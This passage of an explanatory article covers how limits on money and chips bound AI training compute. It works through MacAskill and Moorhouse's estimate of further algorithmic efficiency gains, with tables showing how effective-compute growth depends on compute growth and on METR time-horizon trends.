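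Money sets a similar limit. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a training run cost $1 billion in 2026, its counterpart would cost $150 billion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2032. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, also predicts that further scaling after 2030 will cost trillions of dollars, which would make developers rely more on gradual gains in efficiency.

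Companies can also choose not to use all their compute for larger training runs. Transformer, a news site about AI, partly attributes the pause in very large runs up to 2025 to a shortage of chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000. But researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

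### The estimate of a further thousandfold gain

MacAskill and Moorhouse connect the two kinds of limit by assuming that efficiency will keep rising with compute in the same proportion as before. They also assume that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000 times. If compute grows 4.5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, compute increases tenfold about every year and a half, and efficiency rises 5.4 times over the same period. Over the four tenfold increases that make up 10,000, they calculate from the unrounded figure that efficiency would rise about 835 times, which they round to 1,000. Effective compute would then rise about 10 million times.

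The result is very sensitive to the rate of past progress:

| Past gain in efficiency per year | Further gain with 10,000× more compute |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 12× |
| 3× | 835× |
| 10× | 1.3 million× |

The assumption that efficiency growth stays in constant proportion to compute growth matters as much as the rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the 10,000-fold increase in compute to take about a decade, an average of 2.5 times a year, so under that assumption efficiency would only double each year. If efficiency instead kept tripling each year regardless of compute, it would rise about 59,000-fold over the decade. They also consider a faster scenario in which AI automates the research and efficiency rises a billionfold in total.

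### What a slowdown in compute would do to technique

If compute grows more slowly, progress in technique may slow too, depending on what drives it. Suppose compute has grown fourfold a year and technique has added a factor of 2.5, for a total of 10 times a year, and companies then stop increasing their spending. Compute would still grow about 1.5 times a year, because that is how fast Epoch AI estimates chip performance per dollar is improving.

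If every technique gives the same gain at every scale, and research continues as before, technique keeps improving by a factor of 2.5 a year. If some techniques help more in larger training runs, part of that gain disappears when compute grows more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues' early estimates were a factor of 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 at the frontier, so the frontier gained an extra factor of about 1.7. If that extra factor comes entirely from compute growing fourfold a year, it shrinks to about 1.2 when compute grows only 1.5 times a year, and technique as a whole improves by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

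The constant proportion that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume is more severe. Technique would then improve only 1.3 times a year, and it would stop improving altogether if compute stopped growing. This could happen if new ideas came only from experiments that needed ever more compute. The total growth in effective compute per year would be:

| Growth in compute | Gains independent of scale | Gains partly dependent on scale | Gains in constant proportion to compute |
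|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 10× | 10× | 10× |
| 1.5× | 3.8× | 2.6× | 2.0× |
| None | 2.5× | 1.5× | 1.0× |

Progress slows in every column. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, the improvement that used to take one year would take about 1.7 years in the first case, 2.4 in the second and 3.4 in the third. If compute doesn't grow, it would take 2.5 years in the first case and almost six in the second. In the third case, it would never happen without more hardware, even though physics leaves vast room for better software.

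The estimate for the middle column comes from pretraining up to 2023, and later progress seems to depend less on training compute. *METR Time Horizons* bases this argument on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, up from about threefold before, while the cost of compute grew no faster than it had. The post predicted that growth would return to its old pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of companies' compute. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to the post's 3.5.

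But the companies' total compute kept growing during these years, which gave their researchers more chips for experiments even when released models took little training compute. These years are therefore evidence against a strict link between progress in technique and the size of training runs, but they don't show how fast technique would improve if the supply of research chips stopped growing too.
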